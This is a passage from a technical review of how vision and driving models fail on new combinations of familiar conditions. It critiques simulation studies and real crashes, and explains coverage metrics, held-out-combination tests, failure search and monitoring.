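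The second half of that conclusion is less secure. Measuring a drop from spring to summer requires a model trained in spring, and the only one the study describes is a small network without pretrained features, trained on five recorded drives. The drops from a rural summer day also include much stronger models, so the 28.6% and the 81% may differ because of the models rather than the conditions. There is also no figure for spring to summer alone, which is needed to calculate the interaction. The 84.6% drop for a change of season alone is even odder, but the only autumn-trained model in the study learned from a single recorded drive.

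#### With and without pretrained features

Some of the models used features from a foundation model (DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, which links images to language). The foundation model stayed fixed, and only a small network on top of it learned to drive. The table shows average success by the number of changed factors:

| Model | Training condition | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
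| BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |
| CLIP features | not given | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| DINO features | not given | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Vision transformer, no pretrained features | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Convolutional network, no pretrained features | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames at a time | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Recurrent network, 16 frames at a time | 59.0% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% |

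Pretrained features help a great deal. Without them, most of the drop in performance comes with the first change, at least for models that see one frame at a time. Mallak and Maalouf describe the models that see 16 frames as more resilient to a first change, but these models succeeded only about 60% of the time in the training condition, so their success rate had less room to fall.

The paper also states that models with pretrained features stay above about 85% under two or three changes, but at two changes, CLIP is just below 85% and DINO is about three points below it.

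Success in the table rises again at three changes, and the detailed results for BLIP-2 show that this comes from which conditions are averaged. Its averages cover five conditions with one change, seven with two changes and only three with three changes. BLIP-2 does worst in a city on a dry day, where it succeeds 60.6% of the time with cars and 63.6% with animals. These two results lower the averages for one and two changes, but the average for three includes no such condition. Without them, the averages would be about 96%, 92% and 90%, which is the steady decline one would expect.

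BLIP-2 unexpectedly did much better in a city at night (84.8%) than by day, possibly because of street lighting. The night routes may instead have been easier to drive, since the simulator, VISTA, builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Constant Eye* by changing only the look of 2,304 recorded scenes, for example to heavy rain or dusk, and leaving the road layout almost exactly as it was. Three kinds of driving model did significantly worse on the altered scenes, so a change in appearance is enough to cause failures.

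The best features are also the slowest. With BLIP-2, each decision takes about 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph covers 47 metres. DINO needs about a sixtieth of that time.

#### How much of this is recombination?

Very little of what the study tests is recombination of familiar values. A model trained in one condition has seen only one value of each factor, so it has no familiar values to recombine. For such a model, the city and the night are both new, and a city at night changes two factors at once. The study therefore measures how models perform when several factors change together, which is a broader question than whether they can recombine familiar values.

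The same is true of many tests of driving in bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained object detectors only on clear days and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Accuracy fell by up to 62.9% at night, but night was itself new to the detectors, and the test images came from a different collection than the training images.

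One model in the study by Mallak and Maalouf comes close to a test of recombination. It trained on rural days, rural nights and urban days, all in dry summer weather with cars. The missing cell is an urban night, just as old tyres on a wet road were missing from the braking table. There is no result for that cell with cars, but there are results for all four cells with animals in place of cars:

| | Day | Night |
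|---|---|---|
| Rural | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| Urban | 87.5% | 86.8% |

An additive rule would predict 87.5 + 85.7 − 96.9 = 76.3% for the urban night. The model that learned about cities and darkness separately did ten points better. This isn't evidence of successful recombination, because the model that trained only on rural days did almost as well, scoring 86.0% in the same condition.

### A hidden stop sign in bad weather

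*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a second simulation study, tests perception alone. The team, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used CARLA, a simulator that draws its scenes with computer graphics. A car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, and five widely used object detectors try to recognize the sign.

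The first round combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second round added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more obstacles. The detectors pass if their average confidence reaches 0.75 while the car is still at least 25.55 metres away, the distance it needs to stop on a dry road.

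In many scenarios they passed easily. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful kinds of weather, and the detector that Vassilev and colleagues show in detail lost confidence as fog thickened at every degree of obstruction. These are some of the failures:

| Scenario | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence stays above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Parked ambulance partly hides the sign, clear day | about 0 | 13.5 m |
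| Same ambulance, rainy night | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Same ambulance, rainy day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, night with rain, fog and cloud | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree partly hides the sign, heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Sign with altered colour and texture, clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Same altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues cite the bad-weather cases as evidence that difficult conditions compound each other. The first four rows support this only weakly. The ambulance alone made the detectors fail on a clear day, and rain, fog and darkness delayed recognition by only another metre or two. For the altered sign, fog and a low sun cut confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02. But all eight simulated cases the paper describes in detail involve a hidden or altered sign, so they can't show how much of that loss the weather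 alone would have caused.

The test keeps the required distance at 25.55 metres even when it rains, as if the road were dry. By the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, a driver with a one-second reaction time needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt. The test therefore misses an important interaction, because rain makes the sign harder to see and also means that the car has to see it from farther away.

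They also drove a real car toward a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 25 mph, the detectors' confidence was still about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 10 mph, confidence rose early, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 metres away, and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. A car that had started to brake might have stopped braking during that dip.

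None of this is a clean test of recombination either. The detectors learned from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and nobody has catalogued which combinations of weather and obstruction it contains. CARLA's graphics are also unfamiliar to a model that learned from photographs. And a sign partly hidden behind an ambulance is hard to recognize however good the training data is.

Vassilev and colleagues tested every combination, and they explain that the number of scenarios grew so quickly that they couldn't include more factors or finer steps. Search methods try to avoid this problem.

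### Robots with new goals

AnyGoal, a benchmark by Nam and colleagues, is a much better test of recombination, because each position and movement in the new tasks is familiar by itself. It tests five world models that learn from images and three simpler predictors that receive the exact positions of all objects. All eight trained on expert runs of one task and then had to help a robot with another.

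A planner uses the model to try out actions before the robot moves. It simulates 300 sequences of actions, draws new ones that resemble the best 30, and repeats this 30 times. The robot carries out the result for 25 steps and then plans once more. The table shows how often it reached its goal:

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
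| **Push-T** (training task): push a block to a target | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T: stay away from the block | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T: a new task with contact | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |
| **Insert-Peg** (training task): put a peg into a slot | 26.7% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Avoid-Peg: move without touching the peg | 28.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% | 92.0% |
| Extract-Peg: pull the peg out | 6.0% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |

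The last column shows results for a model that doesn't have to interpret an image. It recombined positions and movements almost perfectly when the robot moved through free space, but much less well when the robot had to handle an object. The theory of additive tables predicts this difference. In free space, a step to the left has the same effect everywhere, so the effects of position and movement add together. When the robot touches a block, the effect of the same step depends on where it touches the block, so position and movement interact.

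On Avoid-T, the predictor with exact positions succeeded every time, so the failures of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM must have more to do with how they represent images than with prediction. Even when the block and the robot arm are both familiar, a new arrangement of the two produces an unfamiliar image. The Sensorimotor World Model didn't have this problem. Its training includes inferring which action led from one image to the next, which may have forced it to represent the effects of actions. However, it failed on the tasks with contact, as the other models did.

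Nam and colleagues also tested whether LeWorldModel had learned a shortcut. They kept the situation fixed, replaced the expert's action with a range of other actions, and measured how much the model's internal predictions changed. The predictions changed less in situations where the experts nearly always did the same thing, so the model seems to have partly learned what experts do next in those situations instead of what an action causes. A driving model could fail in the same way. If every driver in its data slows down before an icy bend, it may predict that the car will slow down there whether or not anyone brakes.

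Because no model trained on the new tasks, the success rates can't be used to tell how much of a drop comes from the new combination and how much from a harder task. Difficulty clearly varies, because on another task, moving a cube, the success rate of the predictor with exact positions rose from 30.0% in training to 95.3% on one of the new variants.

Prediction errors are better evidence because they don't depend on the planner. The same predictor's one-step error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, but only 1.2 times as large on Avoid-T. The error on Push-T was tiny, which makes the 476-fold increase look dramatic. Still, contact alone can't explain the increase, because Push-T also involves contact.

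Nam and colleagues also prove that training doesn't need to cover every overall combination if each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs and training covers those few inputs together. For example, how a block moves might depend on the robot's hand and the block, and nothing else in the room. The proof assumes that the model has already learned these local rules correctly. How to learn them from expert runs is an open problem.

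### Two failures on public roads

Nobody controls the factors on the road, and manufacturers usually keep their training data secret. For each event below, we can still ask whether its parts were familiar, whether their combination was new, and whether there is evidence that the combination caused the failure.

#### A woman with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing its mind about what she was:

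| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
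| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The individual factors were familiar. The system had categories for pedestrians and bicycles, Uber allowed tests at night, and the road was dry and lit. The drive therefore fell within the system's *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which it was designed to work. Pedestrians also used this stretch of road. The city later counted 66 there in one day, though a nearby concert may have raised the number.

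Pushing a bicycle across a dark road was at least a less usual combination, since people with bicycles mostly ride along the road and many pedestrians cross at crosswalks. One might expect a model trained on few or no such images to keep reclassifying the woman, as this one did. But the timeline can't confirm this explanation, because it shows how the system classified her and not which images it was trained on.

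Rules written by people turned an uncertain classification into a crash. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it lost track of the woman's movement across the road. It then predicted that an unknown object would stand still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Fortune (2019) quotes a blunter statement from the investigation, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

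The first two problems, unstable labels and not keeping a record of where an object has been, might each have been harmless without the other. This is an interaction, but between two parts of the software. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when the label changes.

The car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before the impact, when it was still about 50 metres away. Under the system's own limits on braking, a stop from 45 mph takes a little over 40 metres. When the system finally recognized the danger, it suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid.

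The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, but she was looking at her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk management, the pedestrian's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. The Tempe crash is therefore a poor example of a learned model failing only because of a new combination of familiar factors, though such a combination may have contributed.

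#### A pickup truck on tow in Phoenix

The case that best matches combinatorial shift is a minor accident. On 11 December 2023, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling through Phoenix. Silicon UK, in *Waymo Recalls Hundreds Of Vehicles Over Software Error*, reports that the pickup faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

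Pickups, tow trucks and turn lanes are all ordinary for a robotaxi, but this pickup was unusual because it pointed one way and moved another. KERO's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* quotes the company's blog, where Waymo explained that its cars wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo began to update its software nine days after the collisions and later recalled the software of as many as 444 vehicles.

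Here the company itself attributes the failure to the combination. The second collision supports that explanation, since two cars made the same mistake with the same truck within minutes. It also shows why such gaps matter more for a fleet than for a single driver, because every car with the same software has them. But it is unclear from the explanation whether the training data contained other vehicles towed backwards, or whether the faulty prediction came from a learned model or a written rule. If the data contained similar tows, only the angle was new, and the failure would be closer to extrapolation beyond the range of the training data.

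### What an average can hide

Waymo's own analyses find that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. For a passenger judging the risk of an ordinary ride, this comparison is far more useful than a list of strange incidents.

The overall crash rate reveals little about rare combinations, however, because each situation counts only in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but in a situation that makes up one in every 10,000 miles, its cars have injury crashes at 100 times the average human rate. That situation adds only 1% of the human rate to the fleet's overall rate. Without it, the fleet would have 81% fewer injury crashes instead of 80%. The danger would also take a long time to detect. Waymo's cars had driven themselves more than 10 million miles by the time of the Phoenix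 recall, KERO reports, and only about 1,000 of those miles would have been in such a situation.

The injury-crash statistic excludes failures that injure nobody. The collisions in Phoenix would not count for this reason, although they exposed a fault that could injure someone in slightly different circumstances.

The average crash rate also depends on the mix of roads, weather and traffic in which the cars have driven so far. Waymo influences that mix by choosing where the cars drive. If it expands to places with more snow, some combinations of conditions will become more common and others less so, and the old average may no longer apply. One could calculate a new average from the crash rate in each combination, but only for combinations in which the cars have already driven enough miles to measure that rate.

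## How can weak combinations be found before deployment?

A random test split has about the same mix of combinations as the training data, so a combination missing from training is also missing from the test, and errors on a rare one barely affect the score. On CANDID-PTX, a classifier could misread every image of a drain without a pneumothorax and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy.

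Random splits hide failures on new factor values in the same way. In one of the simulated cases in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier scored 93.0% when training and test sets both mixed patients from all medical centres, but only 76.7% when the test patients came from a centre absent from training. To find weak combinations, a developer has to remove specific combinations of factor values from training, rather than a whole value as in that test.

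### Holding out whole combinations

*Complexity Induction* (2026) tests recombination on a small scale. Each image shows a circle, a rectangle or a triangle in one of four colours, which makes 12 combinations. Two of them, such as the red circle and the yellow triangle, are withheld from training. Images of the other ten are split at random, with 80% used for training and 20% for validation. Validation accuracy measures performance on familiar combinations, while accuracy on the two withheld combinations measures how well the model handles new pairings of familiar shapes and colours.

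Every factor value must appear in training, or the test would measure extrapolation instead. In this design, red still appears on rectangles and triangles, and circles appear in three other colours. The remaining cells should also form a single linked group, because otherwise even an additive rule couldn't determine the missing ones. A building dataset in *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2026) doesn't meet this second condition. Its training set pairs hipped roofs only with homes, gable roofs only with commercial buildings, flat roofs only with industrial buildings, and all other roofs only with public buildings. Every value appears, but the data have the diagonal form, so a model that does well on the other pairs must be using something it learned in pretraining.

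The score also depends on which combinations the developer withholds. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) tests whether models recognize an attribute in unfamiliar object categories, and reports that performance falls as the training and test categories become less alike. A good score on one split is therefore weak evidence, and it is better to withhold several combinations in turn. The training set should stay the same size each time, so that a lower score can't be due to fewer images.

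Repeating the test takes a lot of computation because, as *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out, each withheld combination requires a newly trained model. The developer also needs images of a combination to score a model on it, so the test can't show how the final model will handle a combination for which no images exist. It shows only how well a training method handles combinations that the developer deliberately withheld.

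### Counting the combinations in a dataset

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, tests combinations of a few factors rather than all of them together. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) notes that most software faults depend on only two, three or four settings. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives two similar examples from driving. In one, a camera failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two factors. In the other, a combination of three factors (the car's angle, the rain and the direction of the sun) caused sensors to miss street signs, lane markings and pedestrians.

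A *t-way combination* has one value for each of t factors, so "snow, night" is a 2-way combination, or pair. Let Dᵗ be the set of t-way combinations that occur in a dataset D, and Uᵗ the set of all t-way combinations that are possible. The t-way combinatorial coverage of D is

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a second measure, *set difference combinatorial coverage* (SDCC), which compares two datasets directly:

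SDCCᵗ(Test, Train) = |Testᵗ \ Trainᵗ| / |Testᵗ|

This is the share of combinations in the test set that are absent from the training set.

The 96 combinations in the driving study by Mallak and Maalouf can serve as an example. They come from five factors: scene (2 values), season (4), weather (3), time of day (2) and other road users (2). To count the pairs, we multiply the numbers of values for every two factors and add up the results:

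8 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 12 + 8 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 66

Any single condition, such as a dry summer day on a rural road with cars, contains ten pairs. A model trained only in that condition has a pairwise coverage of 10/66, or 15%. Adding rural nights and urban days raises this to 18/66, or 27%. If the model drives in a city at night, "urban, night" is the only one of the ten pairs missing from its training, so SDCC² is 0.1.

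A new factor value also raises SDCC², because every pair that includes that value is new too. Calculating SDCC¹ first shows whether this has happened. If SDCC¹ is above zero, at least one value is new. If SDCC¹ is zero but SDCC² is not, the shift is combinatorial.

Another weakness is that SDCC weights every pair equally. For a model that trained only on dry summer days, rain makes four of the ten pairs new, and so does darkness. SDCC² is 0.4 in both cases, but darkness did far more harm than rain in Mallak and Maalouf's tests.

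#### Covering all pairs with twelve tests

A tester who can't run all 96 conditions can still cover all 66 pairs. Season and weather alone form 12 pairs, and each test contains only one of them, so at least 12 tests are necessary. The following plan shows that 12 are also enough. Each cell is one test:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Rural, day, cars | Urban, night, animals | Rural, night, cars |
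| Summer | Urban, night, animals | Rural, day, cars | Urban, day, animals |
| Autumn | Rural, night, animals | Urban, day, cars | Rural, day, animals |
| Winter | Urban, night, cars | Rural, day, animals | Urban, day, cars |

(A real plan might drop summer snow from the list of possible pairs.)

The plan contains every pair but only 106 of the 164 three-way combinations. For example, it includes snow in a city, snow at night and a city at night, but never a snowy city at night. A model that fails only when all three conditions occur together would pass. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 tests, and each test may need many drives to measure a failure rate.

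#### How much do small tests miss?

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, tested four models that answer written questions about photos on combinations of altered photos and altered questions. They altered each photo in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, so there were 20 versions of the photo, 20 of the question, and 400 combinations of the two. They ran all of these for 1,500 questions.

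For each of two Qwen models, Wan and Wang selected the questions that the model still answered correctly after each change was made alone. The models failed on at least one combination of changes for 29% and 26% of these questions. About 90% of the failures recurred when the tests were rerun, so they were not just random variation. But each question was tested 400 times, and the models failed fewer than 0.6% of all tests. The risk to a user who sends one blurred photo with one mistyped question is therefore much smaller than 26%.

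They then compared ways to choose 25 tests per question. Plans that covered every pair of factors (the type and strength of each change) found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, while plans that started with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) are more optimistic that tests of small combinations can predict results on larger ones. They measured accuracy under one or two changes to an input and used the results to train a simple model, a random forest, to predict accuracy under three or four. Three kinds of change with six levels each, including "no change", make 216 conditions. They ran the 91 with at most two changes and predicted the other 125. Across five tasks, including driving scenes and traffic signs, they report an overall error below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested model. The error was larger when all three changes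 were strong, the case that matters most, and reached 11 percentage points at worst.

The two studies can both be right, because Arif and colleagues predict average accuracy while Wan and Wang look at individual questions. An average can be predictable even if nobody knows which inputs a model will get wrong. Neither study establishes which combinations were in the models' training data, so some of the failures may involve combinations that were in the data but are hard for other reasons.

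### Does coverage predict errors?

The first evidence came from a model that detects aircraft in images. SERC's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020) describes about 22,000 images from Southern California and 10,000 from Northern California. The model trained on the southern images did worse in the north, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse in the south, although it had less data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern images contained 98% of the pairs in the southern images, while the southern images contained only 88% of the pairs in the northern ones. SDCC² is therefore 0.12 from south to north and 0.02 from north to south, and the higher value matches the direction in which performance fell. With only two datasets, however, a random guess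 would have had a 50% chance of identifying the harder direction.

A 2022 study of the same name by Cody, Lanus and colleagues has more data points. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Their four factors were the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and a region in a map of the images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, produced the map. They called an image "covered" if all six of its pairs also occurred in the upright images:

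| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in upright images but not rotated ones | Pairs in rotated images but not upright ones | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

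Cody and colleagues emphasize that accuracy falls steadily as the share in the third column rises. That column counts training pairs that are absent from the test. Their absence shouldn't cause errors, and anything that increases with the angle would also correlate with them. The fourth column, which counts the pairs that are new to the network, barely correlates with accuracy.

The last two columns are better evidence because they compare images with the same rotation. At every angle, the network did worse on images with a new pair. Looking for new pairs is a useful way to pick hard test images, although the digits in images with unusual pairs may also be badly written.

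#### The metric-learning study

Cody and Freeman repeated the comparison on six small public datasets covering subjects such as wine, rice grains and breast cancer. For each dataset, they trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits. They then grouped the test cases by whether they were classified correctly and calculated how many training combinations were absent from each group. The two groups almost always differed, but the size of the difference varied greatly between datasets.

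They suspected that the original factors were the problem and tried *metric learning*, which transforms data so that examples of the same class move closer together and examples of different classes move apart. They cut each dimension of the transformed data into five bins and used the bins as factor values. They tested six datasets with combinations of two, three and four factors, making 18 cases. The best of three transformations significantly widened the difference between the groups in ten cases, changed it little in five and narrowed it in three, all of which used the rice data.

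The difference between correct and incorrect cases probably comes partly from group size. At 92% accuracy on the rice data, about 701 of 762 test cases are correct and 61 are wrong, and 61 cases will usually contain fewer distinct combinations than 701, wherever the errors fall. This would also explain why the difference grew as classifiers became more accurate. The transformations were also learned from the labels of all the data, including the test cases, and a developer wouldn't have those labels for new patients or new roads.

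### Which factors should be counted?

Coverage depends on which factors were recorded. A chest X-ray dataset can contain every pair of disease and hospital, and a model trained on it may still rely on drains if nobody labelled them. In the digit experiment, rotation was not one of the listed factors, and the network classified only 21% of images rotated by 90 degrees correctly, even when all their pairs were covered. Cody and colleagues also found that coverage and error were not correlated without the autoencoder's regions.

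They were replying to a different criticism, by Li and colleagues, of methods that count combinations of active neurons inside a network. Li and colleagues argued that most such combinations never arise from natural inputs, and found no correlation between coverage and errors. SDCC avoids the first objection by comparing two real datasets instead of counting every conceivable combination, but it doesn't help a developer decide which factors to record.

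Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe an experiment that can help with this choice:

1. Build a test set that contains every pair of values.
2. Choose one pair and build a training set without it. Keep the size of the set and all training settings the same.
3. Train a new model from scratch.
4. Compare its results on test images that contain the excluded pair with its results on the others.
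5. Repeat for every other pair, and keep the factors whose exclusion made a significant difference.

For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found). Season affected only recall, and camera angle affected neither. This method uses held-out-combination testing to choose factors, so it needs as many training runs, which would be 66 in the driving example. It also works only for factors already in the records.

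Another approach lets a network find the factors. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) uses a variational autoencoder, which describes each image by a few numbers that vary roughly independently. Dividing the range of each number into k equally likely sections gives kⁿ combinations for n numbers, without human labels. But nobody controls what the numbers represent. One may correspond to the thickness of a pen stroke and another to nothing a person could name, so when a combination has no images, a hospital can't tell which patients to look for. *TEASMA* (2023) notes a further limit of a related method, which measures coverage only for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data.

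Even with the right factors, coverage records only whether a combination occurs, not how often. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (2025), Lanus, Lee and colleagues explain that this matters more for learned models than for ordinary software, because one test containing a faulty combination is enough to reveal a software bug, but one training image may not be enough for a model to learn anything. In their pilot study, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding data did not always remove the effect.

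### Searching for failures

A coverage plan is fixed in advance, whereas a search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues built an early example for vehicles, which they describe in *How Do We Fail?* (2022). The system they tested uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. One part detects vehicles in the cloud, another tracks them, and a third predicts where they will go. The method adds simulated rain to recorded drives:

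1. Start with a 20-second recording made in clear weather.
2. At each moment, choose a rain pattern. The simulator removes some lidar points, shifts others and adds false reflections from raindrops. It also calculates how probable this disturbance is, p(a).
3. Run the detector, tracker and predictor on the altered points.
4. Check for a failure, such as losing track of a vehicle, misplacing it by more than 2 metres, or predicting its final position wrongly by more than 15 metres.
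5. Give the search a reward of log p(a) for each step without a failure, 0 when a failure occurs, and a large penalty if the recording ends without one.
6. Repeat up to 2,000 times, spending more attempts on the rain patterns that have earned high rewards so far.

Because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, the most probable series of disturbances that ends in a failure has the highest total reward. Without this reward, the search might find only failures in kinds of rain that would never occur.

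Delecki and colleagues tested the method on 123 recordings. In heavy rain, it found failures in 51.2% of them, compared with 25.1% for random search with the same number of attempts. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. The method took about 90 minutes per recording and random search about 60, so part of the advantage came from extra computing time. In one failure, a car in the next lane drove straight ahead from a traffic light, but the system predicted that it would turn across the test vehicle's path. That prediction might have made a real vehicle brake hard for no reason.

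The search deliberately looks for failures, so these percentages don't measure how often failures occur on real roads. A search that finds no failures also proves little, since a longer one might find some. Each failure found is a particular pattern of raindrops in a particular scene, so someone still has to work out whether the scenes with failures have a combination in common, such as rain and a partly hidden vehicle.

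Newer methods apply several kinds of change together, and Wan and Wang describe two of them. MoST continuously adjusts the strength of image and text changes and measures how much damage they do relative to their size. VLTest runs each failing combination alongside the original input and each change by itself, which shows whether the failure occurs only when both changes are present.

Wan and Wang's method ranks the 400 combinations by how often earlier models failed on them, then tests a new model in that order. With 25 tests per question, it found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models. With ten, it found about 70%, compared with about 30% when testing started with the strongest changes. The ranking needs complete results from the earlier models, which took hundreds of thousands of queries to collect, so the method is mainly useful to developers who update their models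 often and keep the old results. It could also miss a weakness that only the new model has.

### Finding weak groups without labels

If nobody has labelled the factors, a developer can group the test images by the similarity of their embeddings and calculate the error rate in each group. A person then looks at the worst groups to see what their images share. One of these groups might consist of snowy night scenes, for example.

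Some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% in every group, and it is tested on 100 groups of 20 images each. About four groups will still have a measured error rate of 25% or more. Before acting on such a result, the developer should collect new images of the same kind and test again.

A related method looks for sparse regions in a dataset before training. The guide to *Coverage*, part of the DataEval software package for checking datasets, describes a search for images with too few similar images around them. Its example is a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. Label statistics would not reveal the gap, because "cow" is a common label and nobody recorded the background.

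Similarity alone may be too coarse, however. In a variant of the digit experiment, Cody and colleagues divided the autoencoder's map into regions and flagged all images in any region that contained an uncovered image. At 45 degrees, accuracy was 55% on the unflagged images and 39% on the flagged ones. The gap was much larger when they checked the pairs directly, with accuracies of 49% and 18%. At 75 and 90 degrees, the network did slightly better on the flagged images. The embedding also has to represent the relevant factor. In pathology, groups based on similarity might reflect the hospital's stain more than the tissue.

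### What each method needs

The biggest difference between the methods is that only simulators and image editing can test a combination for which no real image exists. Their results depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

| Method | Labels for factors | Other requirements | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out combinations | Yes | Real images of each withheld combination, and a new training run for each | Combinations that nobody has collected |
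| Pairwise coverage | Yes, or factors learned by an autoencoder | A list of possible values | Unrecorded factors, interactions of three or more, and how serious each gap is |
| Search | No, but someone must choose what to vary | A simulator or a way to alter inputs, and a rule for what counts as a failure | Failures outside the simulated changes or beyond the search budget |
| Grouping by similarity | No | An embedding, correct answers for the test images, and a person to interpret the groups | Combinations with no images, and factors that the embedding doesn't represent |
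| Edited images | For the factors to be edited | An image generator and checks on its output | Shortcuts that nobody suspected |

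## Can a deployed system detect a combination it has not seen?

Suppose that half of a model's training X-rays show both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half show neither. In use, half the X-rays show only a pneumothorax and half show only a drain:

| | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | 50% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax only | 0% | 50% |
| Drain only | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 0% |
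| **Total with a pneumothorax** | 50% | 50% |
| **Total with a drain** | 50% | 50% |

Suppose half of the training X-rays show both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and the other half show neither, while in use half show only a pneumothorax and half show only a drain. Every X-ray in use then has a combination that was absent from training, but each factor is as common as before, so a monitor that tracks the factors one at a time raises no alarm. Tracking the model's answers may not help either. A model that reports a pneumothorax whenever there is a drain would be right on every training image and wrong on every image in use, but it would report a pneumothorax in half of the images both times.

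Checking the pairs of values would reveal the change immediately, but this requires knowing both values for each image, and one of them is whether there is a pneumothorax, which the model is supposed to determine. A car, by contrast, can get the weather, time of day and road type from sensors, a clock and a map, and look up the combination in a table of those in the training data. But such a table covers only recorded factors, and it would also flag unseen combinations that the model handles correctly.

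### Detectors for single inputs

Other detectors score how unfamiliar each input is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. This method, called out-of-distribution detection, doesn't require a list of factors.

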